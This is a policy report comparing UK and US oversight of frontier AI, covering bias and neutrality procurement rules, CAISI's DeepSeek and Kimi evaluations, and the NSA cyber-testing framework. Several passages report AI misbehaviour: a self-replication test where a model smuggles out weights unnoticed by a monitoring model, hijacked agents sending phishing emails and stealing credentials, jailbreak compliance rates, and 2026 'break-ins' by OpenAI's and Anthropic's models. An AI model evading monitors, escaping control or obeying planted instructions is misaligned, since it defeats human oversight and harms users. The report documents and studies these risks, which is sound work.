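The research agenda covers six areas of risk. Most of the topics from the 2023 founding plans are still there under new names.

| Topic in the plans of 2023 | Place in the later programme |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Cyber Misuse |
| Chemical and biological science | Dual-use Science |
| Loss of control | Autonomous Systems |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Human Influence |
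| Psychological impacts | Emotional dependence, a priority under Societal Resilience |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | No area of its own; some work on persuasion and the information ecosystem |
| Privacy harms | No area or stated priority |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | No area or stated priority |

Criminal Misuse, the sixth area, got its own team with the renaming.

The AI Security Institute has built more than 80 automated tests for cyber misuse. It also has specialists test models by hand, because automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model. The institute compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

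The institute publishes little about its work on weapons. The agenda mentions chemical and biological risks but leaves out all details of the Dual-use Science programme. This fits the argument about secret knowledge, but it also means outsiders can't judge how good the work is.

To test for criminal misuse, the institute and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. The researchers reworded the requests many times and put them to various models, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The early tests covered only text and single questions, and they measured whether a model complied, not whether its advice would work.

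The autonomous systems team studies whether models could escape human control. It built 50 tasks related to self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. Success rates on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute had no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

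The institute's most prominent warning has since been about loss of control. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read out part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

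The Societal Resilience team looks least like a security team. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. The team plans to map who uses AI and for what, study which groups are most vulnerable, and fund outside research. A teenager's attachment to a chatbot is a social harm of the type that Sunak's government had in mind, and it involves no attacker or threat to national security.

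Birtwistle was therefore right that bias had gone, but the institute still covers much more of the old societal agenda than its critics feared in February 2025. Bias may come up again indirectly, because the Societal Resilience team is also interested in how people use AI in education, health care and justice. It would be hard to study AI in the courts seriously without considering unequal treatment.

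### Persuasion as a borderline case

The AI Security Institute's work on persuasion fits the word "security" only loosely. The Human Influence section of its research agenda covers the risk that people will use AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive others, or to influence them without their noticing. The institute has also run large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published the study in *Science*.

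Persuasive models matter for security because a fraudster or a hostile government could use one on millions of people at once, although someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot has not necessarily been attacked. Harmful manipulation is on the Code's fixed list for much the same reason.

The founding paper listed persuasion under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts, but bias only under societal impacts. This probably helps to explain why persuasion survived the change and bias didn't. A malicious person can use a model's ability to persuade, whereas a model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. But emotional dependence also survived, and it often involves no malicious person either. Politics, as well as the institute's criteria, seems to have influenced what the remit covers.

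The persuasion research is also in tension with the promise not to focus on freedom of speech. The institute has reported that more people are using AI to research political issues and that models are becoming more persuasive. Any government that wanted to act on these findings would soon have to decide what models may say to voters.

### Access without legal powers

The institute tests models before and after release, but no law requires developers to provide them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the goodwill of the leading companies, and that changing this would require legislation. The institute can download open models without permission, but it has to ask for access to the most advanced closed ones.

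In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

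*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration reversed the request in October. The interruption had lasted 17 days. The institute's scientists were soon evaluating the latest models again, but the British government had learned that another government could stop the institute's main work with a request.

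The institute's dependence on the goodwill of American companies gives it a reason to avoid topics that annoy Washington, including bias, although no minister has cited this to explain the institute's scope. But tests for bias depend much less on early access than tests for weapons do. A government wants to know before release whether a model can help make a virus. Researchers can measure bias in hiring after release, through the same interface that customers use, so the institute could do this without asking anyone.

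### Plans for legislation

By mid-November 2026 Parliament had not given the institute the power to demand a model, but pressure for binding rules was growing. After the Hugging Face break-in, a committee asked, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were enough or was considering statutory requirements.

In October the government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes loss of control among the risks the changes might cover. Ministers also want ways to identify and report near misses, and are preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever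 necessary" and told developers not to release systems they can't adequately control.

These were plans to consider new duties, with the details still to be worked out with Parliament. Even if all the duties become law, they would mainly protect essential services from AI. The October announcement did not include a separate duty on developers to give the institute their models before release.

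## The US position on bias: neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

On 23 July 2025, five months after the British government took bias off its institute's list, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The order covers only federal purchases, so companies may still sell the public chatbots with any political leaning.

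### The harm the White House described

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* starts from the idea that Americans will increasingly learn from AI and need to be able to rely on it. According to the order, building "ideological biases or social agendas" into a model can make its answers less accurate. The White House singled out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for policies meant to help under-represented groups, and called it "an existential threat to reliable AI".

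The executive order defines DEI in AI broadly. The definition includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how a model's output represents races and sexes, discriminating on the basis of race or sex, and building in concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The White House gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them, because its training had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races. In the last example, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

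The Viking pictures were historically inaccurate, and people could want that fixed whatever their views on diversity. The answer about the apocalypse was a moral judgement that most people would find absurd but no evidence could prove false. The White House treated both as failures of accuracy. Much of the later trouble with the order concerns political and moral judgements, for which accuracy is hard to define.

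The word "safety" does not appear in the order. The White House presented neutrality as part of making AI trustworthy, building on Trump's 2020 order about trustworthy AI in government. American officials can therefore consider bias in a model very important without regarding it as a safety problem.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The order sets out two *Unbiased AI Principles*. The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

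Under *ideological neutrality*, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find them.

The ban on encoded judgements applies only to what developers do on purpose. It doesn't cover a slant that a model picks up unintentionally from its training data, although such a model might still not be a neutral tool. The ban also allows users to ask for one-sided text, such as a campaign speech.

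Despite the order's title, its ban applies mostly to hidden slant. A developer can build in a political judgement as long as it is open about it. The order requires the government to let vendors meet this part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the model's specifications, evaluations or *system prompt* (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question).

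The order is harder to apply to hiring. Suppose the developer of Model A, the hypothetical model that marks down applicants from one ethnic group, retrains it until equally qualified applicants get equal scores. The White House condemns both discrimination and the manipulation of racial representation in a model's outputs, and officials could disagree about whether the developer had removed discrimination or manipulated representation. The text favors the first interpretation, because the new scores are more accurate. But "unconscious bias" is on the list of suspect concepts, so a cautious vendor might avoid describing its work in those terms.

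### How an agency buys a model

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. OMB issued them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

The memorandum covers any language model that an agency procures, however the agency plans to use or modify it. This includes models inside other software and, for example, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about benefits. OMB exempted national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also exempted models under free open-source licences, which agencies should still check before use, and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration.

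The agency must then ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as the training process, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

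Most large developers already have documents like these. For a chatbot that talks to the public, though, the agency may decide it needs more. It can ask for the system prompt, the types of output the vendor's filters block, and the methods and results of any bias tests. OMB gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. If the vendor has added its own filters or training to another company's model, the agency can ask about those too.

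The agency can also ask about any training done outside the US, and about changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy the EU's AI Act or the rules of an American state might therefore have to tell the agency what it changed. OMB doesn't forbid such changes, but an official who suspects that European rules make models less neutral could use these disclosures to identify which changes to examine.

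OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. Agencies often buy models through resellers or companies that build them into larger products. OMB asks agencies to be realistic about what these vendors can disclose, since they know only what the developer is willing to share.

Every new contract must include terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies should add such terms to existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending them. OMB wants agencies to label the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end a contract if the vendor violates them. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

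If the benefits chatbot turns out to be slanted, the vendor first gets a chance to correct it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays the *decommissioning costs* (the cost of taking the model out of service). The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Why lawyers call it a disclosure duty

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's briefing for contractors, points out that the memorandum only requires agencies to demand information about how vendors build, train and modify their models. It doesn't prohibit agencies from buying any particular model. Fox Rothschild, another law firm, gave the same reading in its headline, *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025).

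The text mostly supports them. OMB set no pass mark for neutrality, no list of questions and no standard test. Agencies judge a model chiefly by the vendor's paperwork. A vendor whose model does badly on the vendor's own bias test must hand over the result if asked, but is not automatically disqualified. Crowell & Moring also noted that the memorandum treats image generators loosely, since agencies should apply it to them only where practicable. However, two of the three examples in the order were about images.

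The policy involves more than disclosure, because agencies must gather enough information "to determine whether that LLM complies", so an official has to judge whether a model is neutral. Users' complaints will be about particular answers, and an agency could end a contract over them. According to Crowell & Moring, a vendor that fails to meet a material requirement also risks challenges from rival bidders, exclusion from federal work and liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly seek government money on false grounds. These risks give vendors good reason to document a lot and promise as little as they can.

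### What agencies did with the rule in 2026

Much depended on how agencies turned the memorandum into contracts, and two of them went in nearly opposite directions.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a policy dated 8 May, comes with a contract clause that requires much more than disclosure. Under the clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. This prohibition applies whether or not anyone intended the slant.

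The contractor must test for bias, confirm every year that the model still complies, and correct any material bias at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't fix the problem within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the model's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

The tests must check for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". A model that treats people worse because of their race would fail under the same clause as one that favours a political party. Before buying, officials must also assess how the AI could affect civil rights and privacy. At the Department of Energy, at least, the campaign against "woke AI" has not replaced the older concern with discrimination. The policy doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories, because the department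 found the rule difficult to apply to research.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that agencies across the government use, first proposed strict terms and later relaxed them. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and went further than the order. It applied to AI systems in general, not just language models. It banned encoded partisan judgements without the order's exception for those that users ask for or can readily find. It would also have required every contractor to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had modified the system to comply with foreign, state or commercial rules.

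Contractors objected, and GSA published a milder draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the changes, including protection for trade secrets and model weights. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) counts more than 75 comments on this version. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

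GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had removed most of the language on the Unbiased AI Principles.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEI as an example of a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on encoding partisan judgements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
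| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Vendor pays, with no cap and no period to correct the problem | Vendor pays up to a cap, after written notice and a failure to correct the problem | Vendor pays at most 25% of the value of the affected order |

The clause now keeps mainly the truth-seeking principle. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The clause also keeps neutrality in a different form, by reserving the government's right to run automated tests for, among other things, "unsolicited ideological content". A contractor must also give notice within seven days of a material change that makes the model's output more biased. On request, it must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those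 principles.

Such a clause may not satisfy the order, which requires every federal contract for a language model to include terms on both principles. An agency that buys through GSA may still need to add its own neutrality term, and the Department of Energy already has one.

The clause took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its schedule of standing contracts, from which agencies order. GSA issued it as a deviation from its usual regulations, which let it postpone formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the wording could change again.

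In early 2026, the administration ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Department of Defense that was not about DEI. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the department had reportedly demanded to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". GSA's March draft similarly gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose, and it barred models from refusing a task because of the vendor's own policies. GSA narrowed the licence in June. The episode still showed vendors negotiating over neutrality how quickly the government can drop a supplier.

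### The change to NIST's framework

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on the same day in 2025 that Trump signed the order. The plan repeats the aim that AI bought by the government should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". In it, the White House also told the Department of Commerce to have NIST revise its guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

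The framework is a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI. In March 2026, NIST's slide deck *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) listed the instruction among the agency's tasks under the plan. In August, 13 months after the instruction, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described a revised version as "in progress".

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were directing vendors to the existing framework. The Department of Energy tells contractors to follow the framework's guidance, and GSA's March draft asked for documentation consistent with both the framework and the Unbiased AI Principles. A careful contractor would thus have tried to show that its model was free of ideological bias by following a text that the White House considered ideologically biased.

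The revision may have little practical effect. The instruction doesn't mention bias, so NIST could remove every reference to diversity and still advise companies to check whether their models discriminate. Removing references to misinformation could matter more, because organisations using the framework would no longer read about a risk that European and British officials have both taken seriously.

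### Objections, and the buyer's reply

Many of the complaints are about vague terms. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most of the principles from GSA's clause. She took the change as a sign of how unworkable the requirement is, "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias, but she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and said different people would understand it very differently.

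The objection is a good one, and the examples in the order don't help much because they are uncontroversial, such as depicting Vikings accurately. Neutrality is harder to define when a user asks whether a minimum wage reduces employment or whether a policing policy is racist. A neutral answer might summarise the research, give both sides equal space or decline to take a position, and these can be quite different answers. The truth-seeking principle can also conflict with neutrality when the evidence favours one party's view.

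There is also no agreed test for political bias. Researchers have several ways to measure it, and neither the order nor the memorandum specifies one. The Department of Energy's clause calls for "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves unclear who is supposed to write the questions. In its March draft, GSA reserved the right to use its own tests and keep them secret. Secrecy would keep developers from training their models to pass, but a vendor could have lost a contract over a test it had never seen. In June, GSA agreed to explain the basis for any finding of non-compliance.

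Contractors who sell other companies' models can pass on a model card, but they can't retrain the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, told GSA that these companies cannot "guarantee model neutrality", according to Will. Although OMB had asked agencies to allow for this, GSA's June draft placed duties on companies throughout the supply chain.

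Civil liberties groups worry most about pressure on speech. McSherry fears the language could be code for the government deciding that certain content is "ideological" and refusing to work with those who produce it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks the pared-back clause is much less open to political abuse than the earlier versions but still leaves an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor". Both described what officials could do with the language, and neither gave an example of a vendor that had changed its model under such pressure.

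The White House defends the neutrality condition in the order itself. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but has an obligation not to spend public money on models that put ideology ahead of truth. Like any buyer, the government may choose what it buys. A company that disagrees can still sell to other customers, and the government doesn't fine it or block its product.

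This reply seems right for a tool like the benefits chatbot, which speaks to citizens on the agency's behalf. A government that requires its civil servants to be nonpartisan can reasonably require the same of its software. The case is weaker for a model that writes code or sorts files, where political slant would rarely show. OMB partly concedes this by noting that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

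The reply is weakest when a condition on federal sales changes what everyone else gets. Crowell & Moring called the memorandum the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to that point, because the government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services and its terms can shape how companies develop their products. A vendor can satisfy an agency with a special system prompt and leave the public version unchanged, but if it retrains the underlying model, the public also gets the answers the agency wanted. The order makes it easy to avoid retraining, since it accepts disclosure and asks OMB to leave vendors latitude. The Department of Energy's clause lets the contractor propose changes to either the model or its configuration, and the configuration is much cheaper to change for a company with one model and millions of customers.

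## The US position on testing: national security at CAISI and its successor

Federal agencies judge for themselves whether a model they buy meets the Unbiased AI Principles. The government's specialist testers, at NIST's small center CAISI (now CAISSI), look for threats to national security instead.

### The remit of June 2025

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave CAISI the tasks of testing for "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemistry and resisting foreign regulation. The US Department of Commerce also told the center to sign voluntary agreements with developers, compare American models with those of adversaries, track the use of foreign models, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. Another task was to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

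Discrimination falls outside CAISI's remit because its tests are only for capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". Lutnick's word "demonstrable" seems aimed at speculative dangers, and he did not list loss of control, but the word doesn't explain why he left out discrimination, which anyone can demonstrate with a few hundred matched CVs. CAISI's staff had no reason to consider risks to rights, which a developer that follows the EU's Code has to consider before it can dismiss them.

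The center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, was set up during Joe Biden's presidency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The language began to change before the institute was renamed. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new cooperation agreement, in which it no longer mentioned AI fairness among the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias. Lutnick's June list includes neither fairness nor ideological bias.

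The center's methods changed less. Under Biden, NIST had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. CAISI kept the voluntary approach. According to the consultancy EY, the Trump administration announced on 5 May 2026 that the center had signed early-access agreements with several leading developers.

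### What CAISI found in DeepSeek

CAISI published the results of its best-known test on 30 September 2025. The test compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built privately with universities and other agencies.

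The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

The gaps in security were much larger. CAISI tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

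The comparison may slightly overstate the American models' advantage. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). It could not do the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret, so it presumably used their developers' services, which can include extra filters. But filters are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%, and anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights also gets the unfiltered version.

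In the last part of the evaluation, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and looked for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to Ticong, while the American models did so in 2 to 3%.

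CAISI refined the test two months later for a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answer to a test question agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's from September, because CAISI had since added questions and talking points.

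In these tests, a security body examines political content, which the British institute has said it will not focus on. CAISI's remit provides a basis for the tests because it covers foreign influence through adversaries' models. A Chinese model that millions of Americans use could plausibly spread Chinese propaganda, and a government has good reason to check whether it does.

The method requires someone to write a list of talking points, decide which are misleading, and count how often a model agrees with them. With a different list, however, it could measure how often a model repeats the claims of an American party or the White House. CAISI used American models only for comparison, so its results don't show whether those models have slants of their own. CAISI also calls a high score "censorship", although repeating a government's line and refusing to discuss a subject are different problems.

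Lutnick drew a broad conclusion from the DeepSeek results, saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's next report on DeepSeek, in May 2026, is good evidence that the center did not exist to praise American products, though his remarks might make a reader suspect it did.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI combined results from many benchmarks into a single measure of ability using item response theory, a method from exam design that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a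 task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results and put them on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success.

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12 times those of DeepSeek's model, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's own figures had put its model level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and included some that no developer could have trained on.

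But CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It listed this among its key findings, which an office that only wanted to promote American companies probably wouldn't have done. The report has no results on political content, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's newer model still repeats the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

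### Chemistry questions and the measurement of uplift

The center's work on weapons is closer to what the British institute does and to what the EU's Code requires. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement it signed with the center in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin.

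DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them, and reviewers with the equivalent of a PhD checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, but Scale wanted realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein. A chemist can use the same process to make something useful or dangerous.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Their assessments of how serious a question's dual-use risk was often differed from the experts' assessments. Even when a model identified an answer as open to misuse, it usually gave the answer anyway.

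Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more freely when the benefit was high. She found no such relationship. This is worrying, but models shouldn't necessarily refuse more across the board, since that would also turn away students and working chemists. Governments can use the benchmark to see which questions models answer and which they refuse. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the policy decisions remain the government's.

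DualChem also does not show how much uplift a model gives a novice, which is what Sehwag wanted to know. A correct answer provides little uplift if the same information is in a textbook, and a partly wrong answer might still save a novice weeks of work. A human uplift study comes closer to measuring this but takes far longer than running 600 questions on a computer.

CAISSI is now working on how to do such measurements well. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February. ("SI" is the government's new term for AI.) Developers who have signed the EU's Code could use such methods too, because they also have to assess chemical risks, and whether a model helps a beginner make a nerve agent doesn't depend on anyone's view of fairness.

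### The June order and the NSA

In June 2026 the government's most important testing moved away from CAISI. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is almost entirely about hacking. Much of it concerns defending government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities against attackers who use AI. Another part sets up a process for examining the most capable models early.

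Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are above it. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners, and their early access is meant to let them find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar model.

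The order does not name CAISI. The commerce secretary is only consulted, through the director of NIST. The order also covers a narrower range of subjects than Lutnick's list, because a model that could help design a virus but was poor at hacking would not reach the threshold. It does not mention discrimination, ideological bias or civil rights.

The White House added that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft after officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that developers can decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warned that a government collection of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

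### How the government withdrew two models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its version for the general public, Fable 5. The Al Habtoor Research Centre treats that date as the end of the voluntary approach. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, the controls took both models off the market for everyone.

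The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to an October analysis by Lawfare. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, and released it more widely on 9 July.

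Two think tanks that often disagree both concluded that the framework was not voluntary in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours lighter regulation of technology, argued that the order had set up an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

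They have a good case, though "licensing" isn't quite the right word for what happened in June, because a licensing system has criteria that an applicant can try to meet. The Commerce Department acted under export law, which the disclaimer in the order doesn't cover, and companies had no published standard for predicting when it might do so again. A developer in that position will probably accept any request the government makes, so the threat of export controls can make a formally voluntary order mandatory in practice.

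The episode is also an exception to the usual contrast between a strict EU and a permissive US. The American government has no general law on frontier models, yet it forced two of them off the market seven weeks before the EU's AI Office gained the power to order anything similar. It acted because of the models' cyber capabilities, and no American agency has taken comparable action against a frontier model for discrimination.

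### An unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. On 4 August they discussed a draft in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Forlini reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

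Some secrecy makes sense. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn what the agency considers dangerous. These reasons don't apply to how long a review takes, who can appeal or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

A coalition of 28 groups made roughly this distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen and the National Fair Housing Alliance. They accepted that the government may need to withhold some portions of the scheme but argued that it has a duty to disclose the scheme's standards, structure and operation. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages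 smaller and open-source developers, and that members of Congress need to see it while they write laws on the same subject.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's director, who helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would have the assessments checked by independent research centers that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers don't depend on money from developers. Agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that the checks would add time to a review that can last at most 30 days.

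The secrecy also prevents anyone outside the process from confirming whether the framework covers bias, which matters for rights. It very likely does not, because the order asks only for cyber tests.

### The September accord and loss of control

Neither Lutnick's 2025 list nor the June 2026 cyber tests covered loss of control. Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer clearly demonstrated the risk.

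On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord also leaves room for later federal legislation.

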